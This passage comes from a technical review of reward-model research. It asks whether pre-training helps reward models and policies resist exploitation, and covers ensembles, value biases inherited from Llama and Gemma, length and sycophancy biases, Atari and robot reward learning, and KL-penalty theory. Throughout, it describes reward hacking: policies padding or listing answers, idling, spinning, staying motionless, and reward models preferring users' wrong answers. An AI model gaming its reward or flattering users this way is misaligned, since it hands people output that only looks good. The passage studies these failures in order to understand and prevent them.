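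The larger T5 reward model used as a judge had learned from the same preference labels as the reward models it judged, so it might share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those labels. In PaLM 2's ratings, the pre-training ensemble again did better on best-of-64 summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on best-of-32 replies. Its ratings also showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's had. A judge trained on the same labels as the proxy reward model can therefore make a policy look better than it is.

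### Errors that every run shared

Theory predicts that even reward models from separate pre-training runs will share errors if they learned from much the same text. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in the policies' outputs that every member of the pre-training ensemble rewarded, and found five:

- About half of the assistant's replies became lists.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
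- The longest passage that a summary copied from the post also doubled.
- On a third task, where the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became very short.
- Those summaries also left out most numbers.

Subtracting the standard deviation removes no more of these errors than averaging does, because the ensemble members agree. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for outputs near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy towards those distant outputs, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

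The five changes probably have different causes. The labels offer some support for copying and for longer summaries, since people preferred slightly longer ones. They offer no obvious support for lists, which made up roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies. The preference for lists could come from pre-training, or from some quality that lists exaggerate, such as looking thorough. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because all five runs used the same architecture, source of text and labels.

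Short factual summaries pose a different problem. A vague summary is less likely to contradict its source, so a model that measured factual accuracy perfectly would probably reward vagueness too. No base model can fix this, because the reward leaves out part of what people want. Ensembles gave only small gains on this task, and the kind of ensemble made little difference.

### Values inherited from a model family

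The T5 runs all used the same collection of text. Base models from different companies differ in their text, architecture and later training, so reward models built on them could disagree more systematically. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* uses exhaustive token search to examine ten public reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which sampling could miss.

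They applied the idea to two lists of words that psychologists use to study values. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Across 27 wordings of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Another 27 questions asked for the worst thing instead, and the pattern reversed, as expected if the models respond to meaning and not just to familiar words. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

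They also affected the top of the ranking, which matters most when a policy is optimized for the highest score. The ten top-ranked answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to the same words. The instruction-tuned and purely pre-trained versions showed the same pattern, so the difference existed before reward model training.

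They then searched for the words that best distinguish the two language models, without choosing a list in advance. The obvious measure is log q − log p, where p is the probability of a word under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. The trouble is that it gives the largest values to nonsense tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

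score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

Suppose "Love" has a probability of 0.6 under Gemma and 0.1 under Llama, and a nonsense token has probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸. The simple difference is −1.8 for "Love" and 9.2 for the nonsense token. After weighting, "Love" scores −0.63 and the nonsense token scores almost zero.

On this measure, the highest-scoring answer to the question about the greatest thing was "Freedom", and the lowest, apart from a formatting symbol, was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, across sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap usually grew with model size, so larger base models evidently don't have more neutral values.

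The difference between the two families of reward models shows that human preference data didn't determine their answer to whether freedom is greater than love. That question has no correct answer, so the difference doesn't show that either family is wrong. The study covered mostly one-word answers and trained no policies against the reward models, so it doesn't measure how much such a difference would change a policy's longer answers.

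### How much preference data removes the difference

Public reward models also differ in their preference data and training methods, so the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They trained one pair on Skywork, a set of about 77,000 comparisons, and repeated the token search after every 1,000 training steps.

Training on the labels narrowed the gap in values between the two models over the first 4,000 or so of nearly 9,600 steps, and the remaining gap then stayed about the same. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy".

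The researchers also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, the collection Yang and colleagues used for GRM. The gap shrank with larger datasets and largely disappeared at roughly 100,000 comparisons. Many preference datasets are smaller than that, including the one Stiennon and colleagues released.

Every run made two passes over its data, so runs with more comparisons also trained for more steps. The gap could therefore have shrunk partly because the weights moved further from their starting values, not only because the extra labels added information. The Skywork run is evidence against this explanation, since its gap stopped shrinking while training continued. All the runs used LoRA, and training every weight might remove more of the inherited difference.

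Even 100,000 comparisons did not always close the gap between reward models. One built on Alibaba's language model Qwen 2.5 favoured communion words more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model remained after 106,000 comparisons, and on Skywork the gap seemed, if anything, to widen during training.

Public versions of GRM also kept a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their extra text loss is meant to preserve the base model's features, and the researchers suggest that it might also preserve the base model's values. This remains a guess, because the researchers didn't train an ordinary reward model on as much data. If they are right, the loss that helped GRM resist over-optimisation would also make inherited biases harder to remove. Salman and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they froze the pre-trained layers of image classifiers.

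### When the labels matter more than the base model

Labels influence some biases more than others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models that allow a rough comparison. The developer Skywork trained three of them, using the same procedure on different base models. The fourth, from the research institute AllenAI, is built on Llama 3.1 8B, as is one of the Skywork models. The fifth, built on a smaller language model called DeBERTa, is older and much weaker than the others.

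In one test, the researchers took a correct and an incorrect answer of similar length to a school mathematics problem, then had a language model pad the correct one to nearly three times its length. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often with or without the padding. In another test, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers to questions on several subjects. A third test used questions that the reward model otherwise got right. The user's message suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers measured how often the reward model then preferred it.

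| Reward model | Base model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure | Preference for the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 points | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 13.9 points | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 0.6B | 11.8 points | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| AllenAI | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 points | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
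| Older model | DeBERTa | 34.2 points gained | 9.4 points | 63.3% |

Switching the 8-billion-parameter base model from Llama to Qwen while keeping Skywork's training procedure changed the results by 6.4 points for padding, 4.0 for uncertainty and 7.1 for agreement with the user. Keeping the Llama base but switching from Skywork's training to AllenAI's changed them by 17.5, 4.5 and 27.5 points. The preference data and training method apparently mattered more than the base model for padding and agreement, and about as much for uncertainty. Each comparison uses only one pair of models, so the sizes of these differences are very uncertain.

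The direction of the length bias also suggests that it comes from the labels. The older model strongly favoured padded answers and the four newer ones penalised them, and a policy could exploit either bias. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and they seem to have overcorrected, so that the reward models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

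All five models penalised uncertainty, whatever their base model. The bias could come from pre-training, if confident text is more common in the pre-training data, or from labellers who prefer confident answers. Comparing base models can't identify the source because every model shares the bias, as with the lists in the T5 experiment.

Fein and colleagues did find a subtler sign of sensitivity to language models' styles. For each of ten language models, they measured whether an answer was more probable under that model than under the others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. A policy could therefore raise its reward slightly by imitating a favoured model's style. The researchers suspect that reward models learn these styles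 from preference data, much of which language models wrote, so the sensitivity need not come from the base model.

They also tested whether they could remove biases without retraining. To find a direction for length in a reward model's hidden states, they subtracted the average hidden state for concise answers from the average for padded ones, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction p. They then replaced each hidden state h with

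h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. For the AllenAI model, accuracy with padded answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while accuracy with concise answers stayed at about 81%. A single direction therefore carried most of the bias. This fits the theoretical expectation that length is easy to read from a language model's features.

The same method failed for agreement with users. On one set of questions, it reduced the Skywork Qwen3 8B model's preference for users' wrong answers from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model was wrong and the user right, its preference for the user's answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Agreement with a user is often good evidence that an answer is correct, so a reward model can't just ignore it. Better features might help a model distinguish users' right answers from their wrong ones, but they wouldn't remove the reason to rely on agreement.

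Correcting a reward model's bias may also do little to improve a policy. Fein and colleagues used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems. Removing the length direction brought the average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same problem close to zero, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Pre-training thus gives reward models a strong prior that is not neutral. This prior has the most influence on questions the labels seldom address, such as whether freedom matters more than love. It apparently has less influence on qualities that developers target with their data, such as length. The choice of base model therefore affects the reward model's values, even if another base model would give the same accuracy.

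### Why larger reward models are harder to exploit

If pre-training also makes reward models more robust, the benefit might show up as models grow, because larger language models generally learn more from their pre-training text. Gao and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on size. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of their proxies, which differed in size but not in preference data, and fitted formulas to the gold reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R is

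R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly optimisation eventually reduces it. Under best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 0.63, at a KL divergence of 1.6, or about 12 answers per prompt. If β is 0.2 instead, it peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.3, or about 1,400 answers. Halving β therefore doubles the peak gold reward and allows far more optimisation before the gold reward declines.

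In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. Under reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant across sizes, so almost all the advantage of a larger reward model came from its lower β.

Gao and colleagues argue that the two coefficients measure different errors. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with a variance of 3 for quality and 1 for noise. Selecting outputs with high scores then selects partly for noise, and each extra point of proxy score brings an average of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, points of quality. This noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward but never makes it fall. They therefore interpret β mostly as a measure of how badly the proxy handles outputs unlike its training data, and its decline with size as an improvement in robustness. If pre-training helps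 reward models extrapolate, it should lower β.

But these experiments can't show that pre-training is responsible. Every proxy started from a pre-trained network, so a larger proxy had both more capacity to fit the preference labels and better features to start with. It was also closer in size to the gold model, and may have shared more of its errors. To separate capacity from pre-training, we would need to compare networks of the same size that were pre-trained on different amounts of text. Tu and colleagues' comparison of BERT-Base with RoBERTa-Base comes close, but there is no equivalent for Gao and colleagues' curves.

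*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It reports that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when gold reward is replaced with win rate as judged by GPT-4. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. This suggests that reliance on shortcuts might change with model size, though the effects of size and pre-training are again hard to separate.

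Larger reward models aren't less biased in every respect, either. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B favoured answers that agreed with users' mistakes less than the one built on Qwen3 0.6B did, and it penalised uncertainty less. But its accuracy fell slightly more when correct answers were padded. Both models were trained on data curated to counter length bias, so the larger model's greater capacity may have helped it learn to penalise length too much.

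Gao and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility, that two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Their results with best-of-1,000 sampling weakly supported this. If they are right, pre-training makes reward models harder to exploit only by making them more accurate, and developers could get the same robustness by collecting more labels. Those labels would have to be for new comparisons, because training on the same data four times gave no better gold scores than training on it once, while training on four times as much data gave substantially better scores.

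POLAR counts against this idea, since its extra pre-training stage produced much better policies than its accuracy on human preferences would suggest. The T5 experiment conflicts with the idea less than it first seems to. Models with equal accuracy chose different outputs, but Eisenstein and colleagues don't report whether some single models led to consistently better policies than others.

None of these studies includes a reward model without pre-training, so they show that changing the base model changes the reward, but not what would happen without one. The T5 experiment could be extended to test this by adding a group of T5 networks with random starting weights. This would require no new pre-training, because Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pre-trained networks. The added networks would need more comparisons to reach the same accuracy, and a gold model could label these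 extra comparisons.

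## Reward learning from images, video games and robots

Reward models for video games and simulated robots don't have to learn language, as those for text do. They are small, and researchers have trained useful ones on as few as 66 comparisons, so an experiment can easily include a model without pre-training.

### Pre-training on the same demonstrations

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a direct test. It applied a method called Bayesian REX to five Atari games. For each game, there were 12 recorded playthroughs ranked by score, which make 66 pairs. A network turned each group of four successive frames into 64 features, and the reward was a weighted sum of those features.

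They trained the features with a ranking loss on the pairs and with four tasks that need no labels:

- reconstructing the frames from the features
- predicting the features that follow an action
- identifying the action that led from one moment to the next
- estimating how much time separates two moments

They then froze the features and sampled 200,000 sets of weights, favouring those that agreed with the rankings. They trained one policy on the average of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable reward. They also built versions whose features came from the ranking loss alone or the label-free tasks alone, to see what those tasks contributed. The table averages the game scores of the two policies because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which policy.

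| Game | Best demonstration | Ranking loss only | Label-free tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 4,046 | 162 | 5,688 |
| Breakout | 32 | 400 | 364 | 392 |
| Enduro | 84 | 476 | 0 | 311 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 673 | 679 | 670 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,439 | 394 | 1,040 |

Brown and colleagues conclude that the combination beats the ranking loss on three of five games, which is true if we compare the better policy from each version. On average, the combination is clearly ahead only in Beam Rider. The scores are also noisy. In Enduro, the two policies from the combined version scored 135 and 488.

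In three games, the label-free tasks did badly on their own. Features useful for predicting a game evidently may not capture what makes one playthrough better than another, and a frozen network can't learn the missing features.

All three versions learned from the same 12 playthroughs, so extra data can't explain the differences between them. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the generative objective, because it adds four tasks at once and only the first trains the network to reproduce its input. No study of reward models for games or robots appears to separate that effect from those of both extra data and other label-free tasks. The Bayesian REX experiment could do so with one more version, trained only on the ranking loss and reconstruction.

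*SIRL* (2023) compared rewards learned from several kinds of frozen features, including auto-encoder features, features trained on preference labels, and random features. The random features often did better than the preference-trained ones, which may have captured accidental correlations. In a simple grid environment, auto-encoder pre-training improved the study's own method, which uses people's judgements of which behaviours are similar.

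*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) trained features to be consistent over time as a simulated robot moved. With 50 preference labels, the method matched existing methods that used 500. Its policies recovered 83% and 66% of the performance of policies trained on the true reward, compared with 38% and 21% for existing methods. The benefit was large and remained after policies were optimised against the learned reward. However, the feature-training task concerns how features change over time, so the benefit may not come from generating the inputs.

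### Catching policies that do nothing

Brown and colleagues also tested whether their method could flag a policy that exploits the learned reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that never acts scores no points but survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps. It earned 102.5 under the average learned reward, while the best of four ordinary policies earned 57.6 in about 2,965 steps. The idle policy earned about a nineteenth as much per step but ran for far longer.

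The sampled rewards gave idling different scores. Brown and colleagues took the 5th percentile of each policy's predicted returns as a pessimistic estimate. It was −1,557 for the idle policy and 31.5 for the best ordinary policy, so the method detected the exploit.

It failed in Seaquest, where the idle policy had a 5th percentile of 842.5, compared with 25.3 for the best ordinary policy. Almost all the sampled rewards shared the error, as the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles sometimes did. The samples differed only in their final-layer weights, so they couldn't capture uncertainty about the features. Ranking one idle playthrough below the others corrected the error.

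In Breakout, the method gave a pessimistic estimate of 1.0 to a policy that never released the ball and −370.2 to one that scored 401 points. The successful policy played far better than any demonstration, so its play was unfamiliar and looked risky. Again, ranking one playthrough from each policy fixed the problem.

The label-free tasks were apparently unnecessary for catching idle policies. An ensemble of five networks, trained only on rankings from different random starting weights, rated the idle policy below all four ordinary policies in every game. But in Breakout and Seaquest it also rated the weakest of the four above the other three. It may have rated the idle policy low because it had learned to penalise long games, not because it recognised idling.

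Only one case suggests that the extra tasks can prevent an exploit. An earlier version of Bayesian REX, without the full set of tasks, produced a Beam Rider policy that moved left and right between the enemies' lines of fire. That policy scored 2.2 points in 2,000 steps, while one from the final version scored 649.4. But the final version still made errors, rating its own policy almost twice as highly as one trained on the true score, which earned 2,135 points.

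### What pre-training would have to prevent

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how badly a reward model without pre-training can fail. They trained small, randomly initialised networks on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot behaviour, with labels computed from a known true reward. The reward models were accurate on held-out pairs, but policies trained against them usually failed:

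| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards also scored these policies higher than policies trained on the true reward, so reinforcement learning had successfully optimized the learned rewards, and the problem was in the rewards themselves.

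In the training data for the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have favoured a smaller distance. Both shrink as the spoon approaches from the front, but beyond the mouth the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the robot received more reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

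Generative pre-training on the same recordings would probably not fix either error. The recordings contain few examples of a spoon behind a head, and pre-training would not add more. Predicting motion also requires tracking speed, so pre-training could make the misleading feature in the reaching task easier to use. Pre-training on more varied behaviour might help with both errors, but the benefit could then come from the added data.

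Success in the itch-scratching task depends on a combination of contact, movement and force that the reward model failed to learn, even with more data and a larger network. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch. A pre-trained network whose features already represented this event would have a similar advantage.

Other failures can't be prevented by changing how the reward model is initialized. When Tien and colleagues removed the food from the reward model's input in the feeding task, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Label noise also made policies worse without lowering held-out accuracy. Reward models trained on labels from one kind of simulated labeller, which got just under 3% of pairs wrong in one test, were as accurate as those trained on a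 perfect labeller's, but produced much worse policies.

Larger networks did not reliably help. Tien and colleagues compared learned and true rewards using a distance that depends on their correlation:

distance = √((1 − correlation)/2).

In one comparison, a larger reward model matched the true reward slightly better than a smaller one on the training data, but worse on the states that the optimised policies visited. On the training data, the larger model's distance from the true reward was 0.210 and the smaller model's was 0.233, which correspond to correlations of 0.91 and 0.89. On the visited states, the distances were 0.707 and 0.598, which correspond to correlations of about 0 and 0.28. Gao and colleagues found that larger language reward models withstand optimisation better, and theirs were pre-trained. Size may help only when the model is pre-trained, but the tasks in these two studies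 differ too much to establish that.

Tien and colleagues also tried penalising policies for leaving the training distribution. The policies exploited the penalty as well and performed even worse.

### The likelihood of a video as a reward

Another approach takes the reward directly from a generative model, without preference labels. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network called VIPER to predict the next frame in videos of expert behaviour. The reward at each step is

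reward = log p(next frame | previous frames),

so a policy scores well if its behaviour looks like something an expert would do. Across 28 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, VIPER produced policies close to expert level.

The most probable behaviour can be unlike anything an expert does. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips, a typical sequence has about 600 heads, and its log-probability is 600 log 0.6 + 400 log 0.4, or about −673. A sequence of 1,000 heads has a higher log-probability, about −511. A policy rewarded for likelihood would therefore produce all heads, which nobody would see in practice.

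The remedy is to match the whole distribution of expert behaviour. If q is the policy's distribution over videos and p is the model's, then

−KL(q‖p) = average of log p under q + entropy of q,

where entropy measures how varied the policy's behaviour is. The policy that always produces heads has zero entropy, so its total is −511. A policy that imitates the coin averages −673 but has an entropy of 673, so its total is 0, the highest possible. Since entropy is hard to compute for videos, VIPER adds a bonus for exploration instead. Without this bonus, the policies' behaviour collapsed.

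Standing still is the most common way to exploit a reward of this kind. A robot arm moves very little between adjacent frames, so a model can predict most frames well by repeating the previous one. VIPER gave high rewards to motionless arms, and the policies learned to barely move. Escontrela and colleagues fixed this by using every fourth frame, which makes the expert's movement more visible.

Preference-based rewards can also teach policies to avoid motion. *CoRe* (2026) trained a video generator against a frozen reward model trained on preference pairs. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78. At step 500, the reward model scored generated videos above real ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists blank images and motionless clips among the results of optimising visual rewards.

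A model of the whole image also responds to details that don't matter. In Pong, the expert videos never showed the opponent scoring, so when the opponent did score, the unfamiliar number on the scoreboard made the reward noisier and the policy erratic. Hiding the scoreboard made the policies more stable. Modeling the whole input may help generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, but here it made the reward noisier.

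Escontrela and colleagues compared VIPER with a discriminative method that learns to tell expert behaviour from the policy's own. VIPER did better, especially when one model had to cover many tasks. Both methods used expert videos, so the result is some evidence for a generative objective. But the discriminative model keeps changing as the policy changes, which makes its training less stable. Also, neither method learned from preferences.

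Human preferences can also correct a generative model, as in *RENEW* (2026). Policies trained inside a learned simulation can exploit its errors, for example by passing through a wall. If people are asked which behaviour is better, they may prefer the one that passes through the wall because it reaches the goal sooner. *RENEW* therefore asks them which behaviour is more physically plausible, and replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with the simulation's log-likelihood.

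### Vision-language models as rewards

Models that connect images with language can supply rewards for tasks nobody has demonstrated. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. The reward is the similarity between CLIP's features for the current image and those for a description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

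A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, as judged by one of the researchers. For each task, Rocamonde and colleagues evaluated the policy checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward, so severe exploitation would have lowered these figures. The humanoid never learned to cross its arms, and it put its hands on its hips only 64% of the time. Both poses look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP can't distinguish them from it. If so, a policy can get most of the reward by just standing.

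The reward also depended on how closely the simulation resembled CLIP's training images. With the simulator's original colours, the robot knelt successfully 36% of the time. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

Only the largest of four CLIP models taught the robot to kneel, while the other three had a success rate of 0%. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, likewise found that larger models gave more accurate rewards. These results are consistent with a benefit from pre-training, but CLIP's pre-training isn't generative. *VIP* (2022) also reports that existing pre-trained visual features, though useful for control, gave poor rewards when researchers used them to measure progress by distance to a picture of the goal.

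Recent work on robots often starts from much more capable vision-language models, as in *Large Reward Models* (2026). *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on videos of real robots. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to give rewards was more accurate overall than much larger general-purpose models, so training on the right task mattered more than size. Even the leading general-purpose models had large and uneven gaps in accuracy across robots and scenes. Small errors in the reward could noticeably affect the policy.

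In *RoboReward*, unlike in Tien and colleagues' experiments, more accurate reward models also led to better policies. One possible reason is that *RoboReward* tests accuracy across many robots and scenes, whereas Tien and colleagues' held-out pairs came from the same source as the training data. None of the 22 models started from random weights.

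## Whether pre-trained policies exploit their rewards less

Pre-training the policy might reduce exploitation even if pre-training did not improve the reward model. A language model that has learned to imitate human writing is very unlikely to produce the strangest outputs that fool a reward model, as long as further training does not change it much.

### The starting model as a prior

Developers usually keep the policy close to its starting point with a KL penalty. Training then maximises

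average reward of π − β × KL(π, π_0),

where π is the policy, π_0 is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the best policy would produce nothing but the highest-scoring output. Even with a perfect reward, few people would want a language model that wrote only one thing. With the penalty, the best policy has the form that Yang and colleagues used in deriving GRM:

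π*(y) = π_0(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for output y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. If we substitute r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_0(y)) + β log Z, the rearrangement from the GRM derivation, into the objective, π_0 cancels out and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

Since Z doesn't depend on π, the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

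The formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model π_0 is the prior, e^(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. The smaller β is, the more strongly the reward counts as evidence. This prior is over outputs, whereas Erhan and colleagues' prior is over a network's weights, and a language model can calculate the probability of any given text.

Korbak and colleagues note that this view separates two kinds of failure, since the target π* may be bad or training may not reach it. They acknowledge that taking the reward as given is a limitation. If the reward for an exploit is too high, the evidence for it is also too high, and a policy that reaches π* exactly can still exploit the reward.

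### How rare an exploit has to be

Suppose that a policy has only two possible outputs, an honest answer with a reward of 1 and an exploit with a reward of 3. The odds of the exploit under π* are its odds under π_0 multiplied by e^(2/β). The table shows how often the best policy uses the exploit:

| Probability of the exploit under π_0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 95.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
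| One in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| One in a billion | 0.002% | 32.7% | over 99.9% |

A rare exploit with probability p becomes more likely than the honest answer once its reward is higher by more than about β log(1/p). With β = 0.1, that lead is 1.4 points for a one-in-a-million exploit and 2.1 for a one-in-a-billion exploit, so making an exploit a thousand times rarer raises the required lead by only 0.7 points.

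Some exploits are so improbable that even this logarithmic protection is enough to prevent them. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that scored highly on Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model. The best sequence scored 2.24, while ordinary answers from a Llama chat model averaged 0.33. But the chat model gave that sequence a log-probability of about −1,340. With β = 0.1, the sequence would need a lead of about 134 points to dominate the policy's answers, and its actual lead was 1.9. A policy that used it in 1% of answers would have a KL divergence of 13.4 and gain about 0.02 points of average reward.

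Other exploits look like normal writing, so a pre-trained policy already produces them often. Eisenstein and colleagues found lists in about 8% of the replies in their preference data and in about 50% of replies after optimisation. If a policy starts at 8% and β is 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.24 points is enough to raise the share of lists to 50%. The policy's prior is therefore a poor defence against exploits that use length, formatting or flattery, although it works well against nonsense.

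Even a pre-trained policy's resistance to producing nonsense depends on staying close to the starting model. When Yang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, one of their pre-trained policies ended up repeating a nonsense word. Stopping training at a chosen KL divergence also keeps a policy close, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that using the penalty instead often makes little difference. In experiments it cites, the penalty produced more proxy reward at the same divergence, but no more true reward.

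### When small changes can exploit large errors

A KL penalty can also fail when a reward model makes extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as an output's true value plus an error, and ask how likely very large errors are when outputs are sampled from the starting model. The errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.

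If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at almost no KL divergence. They do this by producing outputs with enormous errors very occasionally. Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and that a policy raises the share of such outputs to 10/t. This adds at least 10 points to the average reward. The table compares the KL divergence with that for an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is e^(−t):

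| Error threshold t | Share of outputs above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the divergence arbitrarily small by choosing rarer and larger errors, but this doesn't work with the exponential tail. In the Bayesian formula, a heavy tail makes Z infinite for every β, so the objective has no best policy.

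The policies in this proof may be hard to find by training, and Kwa and colleagues think that reward and KL divergence are more likely to increase together. The problem also cannot occur if the reward has a fixed maximum. Kwa and colleagues did not find clear heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. Starling's scores were close to normally distributed on 16,000 texts from the Llama chat model.

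On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, however, the evidence about Starling's tail was ambiguous. This may slightly favour pre-training, because the tail depends on the starting model's outputs as well as on the reward model, and a policy that starts with ordinary text might encounter fewer extreme errors than one that starts with random tokens. But the random sequences were also much longer, and samples of this size provide little evidence about very rare errors.

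Light-tailed errors aren't sufficient for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty eventually produces arbitrarily good outputs if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. The result agrees with Gao and colleagues' argument about independent noise.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which output quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores outputs perfectly unless they are within one standard deviation of average, where it makes normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The errors therefore average zero at every level of quality. But a score above 6 requires either an output more than six standard deviations better than average, which has about a one-in-a-billion chance, or a mediocre output with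 a large positive error, which has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance. Selecting for very high scores therefore selects mediocre outputs.

They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. If so, a better prior over outputs won't solve the problem unless it also makes the overrated outputs rare.

### Continuing to predict text during policy training

GRM keeps a reward model predicting text while it learns to score. OpenAI did something similar with the policy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The team added a third term to the objective:

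average of [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_0(y|x))] + γ × average log π(pre-training text),

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and γ sets the weight of text prediction. Here π_0 is GPT-3 after fine-tuning on demonstrations, so the penalty keeps the policy near an already fine-tuned model and not near the original one.

The team used the KL penalty to limit over-optimisation. They added the text-prediction term to restore the model's performance on some public language tasks, which reinforcement learning had made worse. The term made little difference to how often labellers preferred the policy's answers, and the results don't show whether it reduced exploitation.

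The text-prediction term may do little to prevent exploitation. The KL penalty applies to the answers the policy writes to training prompts, which is where exploitation happens, but the text-prediction term applies to passages from the pre-training data. A large enough model could presumably keep predicting those passages well while giving exploitative answers to users' questions. In GRM, by contrast, the text loss affects features that the reward head uses directly.

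### Policies that start without cheating

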